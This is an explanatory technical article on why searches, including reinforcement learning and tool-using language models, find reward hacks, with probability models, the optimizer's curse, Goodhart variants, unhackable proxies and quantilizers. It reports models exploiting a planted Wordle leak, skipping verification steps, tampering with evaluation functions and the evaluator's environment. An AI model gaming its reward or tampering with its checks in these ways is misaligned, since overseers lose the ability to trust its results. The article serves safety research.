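# Search-space breadth and the discovery of unintended exploits

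## Search spaces, objectives and exploits

In computing, a search is an automatic procedure for finding something that meets a stated requirement, such as a gait for a robot or a program that passes its tests. Engineers use search when checking an answer is easier than working one out. The things a search tries are called candidates, and its search space is the set of all candidates it could in principle produce. The evaluator is whatever checks the candidates, such as a physics simulator, a test suite or a person with a scoresheet.

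Sometimes a search finds an exploit, a candidate that the evaluator accepts but the evaluator's designer would reject. Machine-learning researchers call this behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and shuts its eyes. People disagree about how far exploits result from the breadth of the search space and how far from the kind of objective, which matters when deciding what to restrict.

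### The search loop

Very different kinds of search follow the same loop. Something proposes a candidate, the evaluator judges it, and a rule based on that judgement determines what to try next.

Evolution is the easiest case to picture. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from people who evolve programs and robots, describes it as replication, variation and selection. On a computer, replication means copying a data structure, and variation means randomly changing parts of the copy. Selection usually uses a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. To evolve a gait for a legged robot, the experimenter might measure how far the robot walks under each controller before it falls, then breed from the controllers that took it farthest.

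In reinforcement learning, the candidate is a policy, a rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. At each step the agent acts, then receives a new observation and a reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a widely used platform for this, built from Atari 2600 games. The reward is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next, so the emulated game and its score counter serve as the evaluator. One trial in the benchmark gave an agent 5,000 games to learn from, each up to five minutes long.

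A language model with tools (it can run code, open files and call other programs) can search both during training and afterwards. Training may adjust its weights by reinforcement learning, as above. After training the weights stay fixed, but the model can still propose a tool call, read the result and try something else. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) contains tasks of this sort with shortcuts available, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that the evaluation depends on. Trying different actions can be enough to find an exploit, even without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with their memory carried over, in an environment with a deliberately planted way to obtain the hidden word. Three of the models found it, often only after winning and losing several games honestly. A model that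 had used the exploit once was almost certain to use it again.

The model need not start out as an agent. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical model that only answers questions. Asked for a better way to get paperclips, it replies with a short script that queries the model for ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. The script performs a search even though none of the model's individual answers does.

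### Four things "breadth" can mean

The simplest measure of a search space's breadth is the size of the agent's action space, the set of elementary actions available to it at each step. An Atari joystick has three positions on each of two axes and a button that is either pressed or not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions.

Eighteen sounds manageable until one looks at the length of the sequences. With *n* actions and *T* steps there are *n*<sup>*T*</sup> of them, so ten steps of the joystick give

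18<sup>10</sup> = 3,570,467,226,624,

or about 3.6 trillion. At sixty frames a second those ten steps last a sixth of a second. To look one whole second ahead, Bellemare and colleagues calculate, a planner would need 18<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>75</sup>, simulation steps. Trimming the joystick helps less than one might hope. Nine actions still give about 3.5 billion ten-step sequences, and an agent with only two actions passes the 3.6 trillion mark at its forty-second step. Because length sits in the exponent, halving it does far more: five steps with all eighteen actions come to just 1.9 million sequences.

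The number of steps in an exploit also affects whether an overseer can catch it. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training agents with less foresight, distinguishes single-step reward hacking, where one undesired action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, which can be much harder to detect.

The breadth of a search also depends on what its representation can express, often called the hypothesis space. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the Go program AlphaGo as its example of a narrow system. AlphaGo's hypothesis space contains sequences of Go board states, not states of the physical universe, so it will not find a plan to bribe the referee however long it searches. There is no such assurance for a search over computer programs that can open files.

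The last sense, which designers most easily forget, is the range of states a candidate can bring about in the evaluator's own software or hardware. A player of Super Mario World can execute arbitrary code from inside the game without any extra buttons. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda on learning rewards from people, cites this trick because an agent could in theory use it to program itself a higher score. The size of an action space also doesn't indicate how much damage an agent can do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* imagines an agent whose only choice, a single bit of information, is whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses.

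A limit in one of these senses can leave the others unrestricted. Removing half the buttons may not prevent the Mario trick. Even if the score counter is perfectly isolated, there are still trillions of ways to earn points while playing badly.

### Nominal and effective search space

All the figures so far are nominal. They count every candidate a search could produce, but searches of this size visit only a small fraction of those candidates. The effective search space is the part that a given method is likely to visit within a given budget, measured in candidates tried or computing time. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines an agent's optimisation power as "the effective search space of policies".

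Atari experiments by Bellemare and colleagues show how much the search method can affect scores when the games and the available actions stay the same. One planner expanded every branch of the future in turn. With a decision every five frames and up to 100,000 simulation steps, it could search only about a third of a second ahead. That is four decisions, and with 18 joystick actions to choose from each time, there are 18<sup>4</sup>, or 104,976, possible sequences. A second planner, UCT, spent most of its steps on branches that had looked promising so far. It also merged actions that left the game in the same state, which are common (in Beam Rider, for example, pushing the stick down does nothing). UCT scored 5,132 in the submarine game Seaquest, against 288 for the exhaustive planner, and 290,700 against 2,136 in Asterix.

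Budget and cleverness are not the only things that decide where a search ends up, because some kinds of solution simply take up more room. Lehman and colleagues relate how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook controller steers there with small corrections. Many of the evolved robots span their way to the light instead. Controllers that spin turned out to fill an extremely large portion of the genetic space, while the textbook design needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part of it, so random variation hits on spinning far more often. (Spinning also coped better with high speeds and with corners, so sheer abundance is not the full story.)

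A search that finds no exploit may simply have failed to reach one that exists. In the Wordle set-up of the *Hack-Verifiable Environments* study, qwen-3.6 and kimi-k2.5 showed no hacking while the other three models did, although the exploit was available to all five.

### Forms of objective

What the evaluator measures and how selection uses the measurement are separate choices. The measured quantity is a proxy for what the designer wants, just as visible mess is a proxy for how dirty an office is. The objective form is the rule for selecting candidates based on those measurements.

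- A single score to maximise. A higher number always wins, however high the number already is. Distance walked and game points are of this kind.
- A pass/fail test, which accepts or rejects and has no favourites among what it accepts. The program-repair system GenProg counts how many tests a candidate passes, which turns a set of such tests back into a score.
- Ranked criteria. The designer puts several measures in order of importance, and a lower one only decides between candidates that the higher ones leave level.
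- A demand for variety. Novelty search picks the outcomes that differ most from the rest. Quality-diversity searches such as MAP-Elites keep the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour, so they still maximise, but only within each kind.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a hybrid approach. The designer states acceptable values for several quantities, and an algorithm looks for a policy that meets all of them on average, with no credit for overshooting.

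### Where exploits come from

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives a useful account of the causes. It defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues had about sixty examples by then, with different sources.

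Sometimes the designer has chosen a bad measure. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

Sometimes the evaluator has a bug. A simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. The agent that ran up points through a flaw in the Atari game Q\*bert is another example.

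Sometimes everything works as it should, but the world contains an unmodelled affordance, a possibility that the designer's picture of the task left out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up emissions from a nearby PC.

Krakovna and colleagues think the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", and that dwelling on the bugs is a mistake. The designer reasons about a simplified picture of the task, while the search operates on the actual simulator or the real world, and the assumptions that fail are mostly about details nobody thought of. They give the example of a traffic-routing system whose designers tacitly assume that the road infrastructure's software has no security holes. They count both the training environment and the reward as part of the task specification, so a physics bug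 misspecifies the task just as a bad reward formula does.

The right repair for an exploit depends on its source. A bad measure needs to be replaced, and a bug needs to be patched. A circuit that picks up radio waves has no defect to fix, so the designer has to either account for more of the circuit's surroundings or prevent it from using them. A rough way to tell a bug from an affordance is to test the candidate outside the simulator. The sliding robot should fail on a real floor, but the radio circuit was found on real hardware and worked there.

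Other papers classify exploits differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* separates reward gaming, where the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. For language models, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, lists exploiting a learned reward, exploiting test suites, manipulating the execution environment and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. The first and last are problems of bad measures. Manipulating the execution environment is a problem of breadth, because the search space includes ways to reach the evaluator. Test suites can fail for either reason.

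A surprising solution can also be a good one. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished Go experts and was pivotal in its game against Lee Sedol, and they acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of novelty apart. Restrictions that would have prevented the flip may also prevent useful discoveries like Move 37.

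### Two explanations

Some researchers blame maximisation for unintended exploits. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) observed that a system optimising a function of many variables, when the objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If giving up a little of something unmeasured raises the score at all, a maximiser keeps giving it up until none is left. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's proposal for "quantilizers", which addresses the same worry by limiting the optimisation. The essay *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that Russell's claim is not immediately obvious. The claim probably holds when maximising pushes the measured variables to values they would not take naturally, but it might not hold when they need only reach plausible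 values.

The other school attributes exploits to the search space itself. MIRI's essay describes drawing a plan at random from all possible written plans, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve some enormously hard technological goal. It claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that succeed at something so hard involve gathering resources and removing obstacles. The thought experiment involves no maximisation, since the plan only has to achieve the goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes a milder version of the argument: just as software bugs are more likely in more complex programs, a viable reward hack is more likely to exist when the agent "and its available strategies" are more complex.

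A hypothetical example shows how the two differ. Suppose 1,000 candidates in a space pass the evaluator, ten of them are exploits, and one of those ten has the top score. With enough budget, a search for the maximum always ends on an exploit, while a search that takes any passing candidate at random does so 1% of the time. If the space is widened so that 9,000 more exploits pass, the first search still always ends on an exploit, but the random search's rate rises from 1% to about 90%. If the 9,000 additions were legitimate solutions instead, the random search's rate would fall to 0.1%. The breadth explanation therefore requires exploits to make up a growing share of passing candidates as the space grows.

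If maximisation causes the exploits, then replacing the single score with a pass/fail test or a demand for variety, in the same space and on the same budget, should remove most of them, and widening the space under those objectives should do little harm. If breadth causes them, they should appear under every form of objective and become more common as the space grows, and restricting what the search can do should help even if it still maximises a score. Both explanations could be partly true. The cleaning robot that shuts its eyes is already hard to explain by maximisation alone. As *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out, capping the reward would not stop it, because a robot that sees no mess gets the full reward without doing anything extreme.

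The search space and the objective are hard to separate in practice. A search that stops at the first passing candidate tries fewer candidates than one that continues looking for the maximum, and a search for novelty explores regions that a search for high scores does not. An experiment that changes the form of the objective therefore usually changes the effective search space as well.

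## Theory: how widening a search changes what it finds

In the simplest model, a search draws each candidate from its space at random, independently of earlier draws. No serious search works quite like that, but the model is easy to calculate with and shows why a wider space sometimes produces more exploits and sometimes fewer.

### The chance of finding an exploit

Let *e* be the density of exploits, the fraction of all candidates that are exploits. A single draw misses them with probability 1 − *e*, and *N* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

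1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If one candidate in a million is an exploit, a search that draws 10,000 candidates at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. The chance rises to 63% with a million draws and 95% with three million. As a rule of thumb, finding an exploit becomes likely as the number of draws approaches 1/*e*, where *e* is the fraction of candidates that are exploits.

Widening the space changes *e*, the density of exploits. Suppose the space grows tenfold and the additions contain no exploits. The density falls from one in a million to one in ten million, and a million draws have only about a 10% chance of including an exploit. If instead one in 100,000 additions is an exploit, the same number of draws is practically certain to include one.

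The formula also shows that a clean test can prove little. If 10,000 draws turn up no exploit, the density could still be as high as one in 3,300, because 10,000 draws would find none 5% of the time at that density. A later run of a million draws at that density would hit exploits about 300 times.

People who sample many answers from a language model use the same formula to estimate "coverage", the chance that at least one of *N* attempts is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example in which applying the formula to an average success rate overestimates coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost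 never solves 44 of them.

Averages can mislead about exploits in the same way. Imagine 100 environments, of which 99 contain no exploit and one contains exploits at a density of one in 10,000. The average density is one in a million, which would imply a 63% chance of finding an exploit in a million draws, but a million draws in a randomly chosen environment find one only 1% of the time.

### The first candidate that passes

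Now suppose the evaluator only passes or fails candidates, and the search stops at the first pass. Let *c* be the density of intended solutions, the candidates that pass and that the designer actually wants. Each draw is an exploit with probability *e*, an intended solution with probability *c*, and otherwise a failure, after which the search draws again. The chance that the search ends with an exploit on draw *k* is (1 − *e* − *c*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>*e*. Adding this up over all *k* gives

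*e* / (*e* + *c*).

The size of the space cancels out, so the chance that the search returns an exploit depends only on the ratio of exploits to intended solutions. In a space with 2 exploits and 2 intended solutions, that chance is 50%. If widening the space raises the counts to 60 exploits and 3 intended solutions, the chance rises to 60/63, or about 95%, so the search is much less likely to return an intended solution even though there are more of them.

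Stopping at "good enough" therefore gives no protection when exploits outnumber intended solutions. According to MIRI's essay, this can be expected for plans that achieve something enormously hard. Widening the search helps when it adds mostly intended solutions. For example, adding 18 intended solutions and no exploits to the space with 2 of each lowers the exploit rate from 50% to 2/22, or 9%.

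A larger budget does not improve the ratio. Iyengar proves a general result for evaluators that sometimes accept wrong answers. In the notation used here, a search that draws *N* candidates and submits a random one of those that pass returns an intended solution with probability

*c* / (*e* + *c*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *c*)<sup>*N*</sup>].

The part in brackets approaches 1 as the budget grows, and the fraction in front stays where it was.

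In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on short programming problems. They let models try again until a solution passed the HumanEval benchmark's tests, then checked it with the far more thorough tests of HumanEval+. A solution that passes HumanEval but fails HumanEval+ meets the definition of an exploit, although most of these are ordinary mistakes. One program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers and passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

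Weaker models produced a larger share of such false passes. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their passing solutions were wrong.

The share of false passes also grew with the number of attempts, because tasks differ in difficulty. The easy ones drop out after a few attempts, and the hard ones that remain are more prone to false passes. If all tasks were alike, the share would stay constant, since each attempt is independent of the others. When Stroebl and colleagues weighted the harm of a false pass at four times the benefit of a correct solution, with no penalty for computing time, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared.

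The exploit rate can rise with no change to the search space if someone sets a harder task, because intended solutions become scarce. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of passing answers are wrong on a problem that the model solves half the time, but 91% are wrong on a problem that it solves once in a thousand tries. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of how to collect training data for mathematical reasoning, found the same pattern when human experts rechecked accepted solutions. The more attempts a problem had needed, the more of its accepted solutions were wrong.

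Searches that build on earlier finds, as evolution does, can also keep repeating the same errors, because the archive of past finds influences what they generate next. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery by AI, shows that when the rate of false passes is fixed, invalid finds can enter the archive faster than genuine new ones.

### Choosing the highest score

A maximiser draws *N* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If *F*(*v*) is the chance that one score falls below *v*, the chance that all *N* do is *F*(*v*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which determines the expected best score. This is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for 1,000,000. It grows without limit as *N* increases, but slowly, roughly in line with √(2 ln *N*).

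How good the top-scoring option really is depends on how much of its score is error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on business decisions, starts with the worst case, in which all the options are equally good and the estimates of their value differ only by random error. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, the highest of three estimates will exceed the option's true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. With ten options the average excess is 1.54, the same as the expected best of ten draws, because the top option's entire lead is error.

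Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these examples with a short proof that the expected disappointment is never negative when the estimates are unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the estimate for the truly best option, which averages zero.

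Real differences between the options weaken the optimizer's curse. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the disappointment falls to 0.54 and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. (*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces the original paper's figure of 0.22 with 0.54.) Shared errors also weaken the curse, because an error that raises every score equally cannot change the winner. A simulator error that makes every gait look slightly too fast therefore does less harm than one that only a few gaits trigger.

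### Thin and heavy tails

A winner overestimated because of the optimizer's curse may still be a very good candidate. We can see when the winner is good by writing a candidate's score as *V* + *X*, where *V* is its true value and *X* is the evaluator's error.

Suppose the true value *V* and the error *X* are independent and both standard normal. On average, half of the winner's score is then true value. The best of a million draws scores about 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4. If the errors are three times as spread out as the true values, the winner scores about 15.4 but has a true value of only 1.54, which a perfect evaluator would have reached with ten draws. The search is wasteful, but more draws still raise the winner's true value.

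The normal distribution has thin tails, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*<sup>2</sup>, for *x* of 1 or more. The largest error among a million draws is then typically over 1,000, while the largest true value is still about 5. The winner is the candidate with the largest error, and its true value averages zero, no better than a random draw. With a small budget, the winner is somewhat better than average because huge errors are unlikely in so few draws. As the budget grows, this gain disappears.

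*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mainly studies a penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during training, but it also proves results for a search that accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of true value and thin-tailed enough, raising the threshold increases the expected true value without limit, provided true value itself has no upper limit. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the average of the whole population. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors have a power-law tail thicker than that of true value, higher scores among the top candidates go with lower true value.

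Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold could describe a satisficing agent, which picks at random among acceptable actions. This connects heavy tails to the ratio *e*/(*e* + *c*), because the densities *e* and *c* both depend on the passing mark. For example, one candidate in 1,000 might be a worthless glitch whose score exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*<sup>2</sup>, while the evaluator scores all the others correctly and their true values are standard normal.

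| Passing mark | Glitches that pass, per million candidates | Intended solutions, per million candidates | Chance that the first pass is a glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 158,497 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 250 | 22,727 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 111 | 1,349 | 8% |
| 4 | 63 | 32 | 66% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.3 | 99% |

At a passing mark of 2, a search that stops at the first pass returns a glitch about 1% of the time, while a maximiser with a million draws in the same space almost always returns one. The form of the objective therefore makes a large difference in this space when the passing mark is low. At a passing mark of 5, stopping early no longer helps. If the glitches' scores were also standard normal, the figure in the last column would be 0.1% in every row.

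Thin tails are not enough on their own, because the error may depend on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal, and the evaluator makes errors only on candidates with true values between −1 and 1. Those errors have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero. The very highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre candidates with lucky errors, so a higher threshold cannot push the expected true value past 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero. It is in fact 1, because among the mediocre candidates the better ones still have an edge, but either way the improvement stops.)

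Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse a similar case in which correct and wrong answers each have normally distributed scores. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. Taking the best of a few samples then helps, while taking the best of very many eventually picks a wrong answer almost every time. The top wrong score catches up with the top correct one at roughly

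*n*\* = exp[(*μ<sub>c</sub>* − *μ<sub>w</sub>*)<sup>2</sup> / 2(*σ<sub>w</sub>* − *σ<sub>c</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>],

where *μ* is the mean, *σ* is the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. If correct answers lead by 2 on average and the standard deviations are 1 for correct and 1.5 for wrong answers, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples. Reduce 1.5 to 1.25 and it moves to about 80 trillion. A wider space that gives bad candidates more varied ways to score could therefore bring the failure from far out of reach to well within an ordinary budget.

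It is unclear which case applies in practice. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with thin tails. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had already found that true performance fell when optimisation against such models went too far. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because a reward model's error and an answer's true value are not independent. That seems plausible to the extent that whatever fools a reward model also makes an answer worse.

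### Variants of Goodhart's law

The title *Catastrophic Goodhart* refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

- Regressional. Selecting for an inexact measure also selects for its noise. The optimizer's curse is an example.
- Extremal. Extreme scores come from conditions in which the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. An anemometer may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a rule for predicting damage from its readings fails in exactly those winds.
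- Causal. Someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, without producing the goal. A teacher who alters grades has not taught anybody anything.
- Adversarial. Another agent with its own goals responds to the measure. In the (possibly apocryphal) story behind the name "cobra effect", the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding them.

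Breadth affects each kind of failure differently. Regressional error needs only a search budget and an imperfect measure, so removing actions does little to reduce it unless that eliminates the candidates with large errors. Extremal failures depend on whether the search can reach conditions in which nobody has checked the evaluator. For example, a physics simulator bug that appears only at extremely high speeds is harmless if no candidate can go that fast. Grade tampering requires access to the gradebook, so removing that access stops it completely, even if the search still maximises the grades.

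Some causal failures are harder to fix. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Length limits would help a little, but there are many ways to pad a short answer.

### When the draws are not random

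The formulas so far assume that a search is equally likely to propose any candidate, but real searches favor some candidates over others. The formulas still work if *e* and *c* stand for the chances that the search's next proposal is an exploit or an intended solution, respectively. These chances can be very different from the proportions in the space. Suppose exploits make up one in a million programs in the space but one in a hundred of a language model's suggestions. A hundred suggestions will then include at least one exploit 63% of the time. Adding a billion programs that the model would never write does not change this figure.

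How heavy a tail is also depends on the proposals. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore looks at how an imperfect reward model scores a reference model's outputs, rather than all possible outputs.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes an example with only five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly. Random draws from the base distribution, the starting source of candidates, have an average true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates two bad outputs that are rare at first. Taking the best of *n* draws initially raises the true reward to about 0.68, but it then falls towards 0.10 as *n* increases and the bad outputs appear among the draws. A restricted method that can shift the distribution only in limited ways ends at 0.60. A second proxy makes its largest error on an output that is already common, so selection lowers the true reward from the start. The restricted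 method is no safer under this proxy, because limiting how far a search can go helps little when the exploit is close to where it starts. In one setting, the method's true reward is 0.04 and its proxy reward is 0.87.

The assumption of independence also fails, because most searches learn from earlier attempts. Suppose an exploit needs ten particular joystick moves in a row, with 18 options for each move. A random sequence has a one in 3.6 trillion chance of succeeding. If the score rises after each correct move, a search that keeps its progress needs only about 18 tries per move, or 180 in all. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as an example of such a search. If the first nine moves instead lower the score, a search that follows the score will probably never make the tenth.

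Simple sampling reaches extreme scores relatively slowly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad family of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, the reward from taking the best of *n* samples grows at most as a power of log *n*. It concludes that this method avoids the most severe failures that heavy tails can cause under a penalty of the kind Kwa and colleagues study. The result gives little reassurance about searches that follow gradients, the directions in which small changes raise the score fastest. Because sampling probes the extreme tail poorly, Kwa and colleagues also tried a directed search for token sequences with high rewards, but it found only modest rewards. There are more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible sequences, so they could not rule out that a stronger method would do better.

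Searches also don't always improve smoothly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) points to experiments in which the true reward rises with the proxy, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. An estimate of *e* from the smooth part of such a run would not predict the collapse. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask only whether the proxy and the true reward rank any two available policies in opposite orders, and make no assumptions about the path a search takes.

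## Theory: what limits on the space can guarantee

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable on a set of policies if expected proxy reward and expected true reward rank two of the policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A pair that ties under either reward does not make the proxy hackable.

Under this definition, a proxy's safety depends on how broad the set of policies is. Adding even one policy can create a bad pair, but a proxy that is unhackable on a set is also unhackable on every subset, because removing policies never creates one.

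### Fewer policies

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If a policy is a list of rooms to clean, the proxy is unhackable on the eight possible policies. A list that scores higher on the proxy includes at least one more of the two counted rooms, and the kitchen can at most offset that difference, so the owner never ends up with fewer clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

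Now suppose the robot can also toss a coin to decide what to do.

| Policy | Proxy reward (attic and bedroom) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic if the coin lands heads, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two "always" policies have the same true reward, so ranking the attic above the kitchen does no harm. But the proxy also ranks the coin-tossing policy above always cleaning the kitchen, which has twice the true reward. Adding a ninth policy has therefore made the proxy hackable, although it was unhackable on the original eight.

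If policies can be stochastic, meaning that they involve chance, nearly every proxy will rank some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Suppose the best policy scores 10 on both the proxy and the true reward, the worst scores 0 on both, and a middling policy scores 2 on the proxy and 6 on the true reward. The proxy ranks these three correctly. But a policy that follows the best one 40% of the time and the worst one otherwise scores 4 on both measures, so it is better than the middling policy on the proxy and worse on the true reward. Some mixture of the best and worst policies will be misranked this way unless the proxy also gives the middling policy exactly 6.

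Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies and for any non-constant true reward, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does. A search can't use a constant proxy to choose between policies, and a proxy that must match the true ranking exactly can't make the simplifications that make proxies useful.

The result still holds under milder restrictions, such as limiting the search to policies whose proxy scores are close to the best, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state. It applies to any set that contains at least one policy and all its near neighbours.

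For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not reproduce the true ranking, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. Deterministic policies, which never use chance, form a finite set when the environment has finitely many states and actions. The choice of unhackable proxies may still be limited. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues find that a proxy can treat two of the four deterministic policies as equal when the true reward does not, but a proxy that treats three as equal must be constant.

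The theorem proves that a suitable proxy exists, but the designer may not have found it. A bad proxy can be hackable even when only two policies are available. Even an unhackable proxy guarantees fairly little. The two-room proxy, for example, gives the robot no reason ever to clean the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that a search would probably never encounter. A proxy that is hackable by this definition may therefore not lead to hacking in practice. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it matters little that the dishwashing proxy wouldn't reward that.

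### Staying close to a base distribution

Another approach limits how much more often a search chooses an action than some trusted source would. In Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, the trusted source is a base distribution over actions, such as those a human might take. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected proxy score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base probability, and samples from those actions in proportion to their base probabilities.

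With *q* = 0.01, actions in the top 1% become 100 times as likely as before and the rest are never chosen. In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. If *D*(*a*) is the base probability of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's and *c*(*a*) is the harm it does, which is never negative, then

∑ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) ∑ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if the proxy gives disasters the highest scores, in which case a maximiser would cause one every time.

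Repeated decisions weaken this protection. If each decision has an independent one-in-10,000 risk of disaster, 10,000 decisions have a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with 1% under the base distribution. The protection weakens further if the harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, and the base distribution takes each with probability 1%, so that all three happen once in a million attempts. If the proxy ranks each harmful step highest, a quantilizer that chooses every step from the top 1% will take all three with certainty, because the factor of 100 applies at each step and multiplies the risk by 100<sup>3</sup>, or a million.

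Choosing a whole plan at once from the top 1% of plans brings the factor back to 100. *Quantilizing* over long sequences also need not be much harder to compute than ordinary optimisation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* replaces the unknown harm with an unknown penalty in the reward and gives an algorithm that finds the resulting policy in polynomial time, so the computation does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

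The guarantee also depends on which unmeasured effects are possible. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a quantilizer offers the best guarantee when unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good. To see why unmeasured benefits matter, suppose one base action in 100 does unmeasured good worth 99 and the others each do unmeasured harm worth 1. The average is zero, but a quantilizer that excludes the good action does harm every time. If unmeasured benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution exactly gives any guarantee.

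Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The quantilizers learned from the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They beat agents trained to maximise the proxy in all three tasks. They beat imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and clearly only at *q* = 0.01. In a pinball game, the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee assumes access to the base distribution itself, but these quantilizers had only a sample of it and could only approximate the ideal policy.

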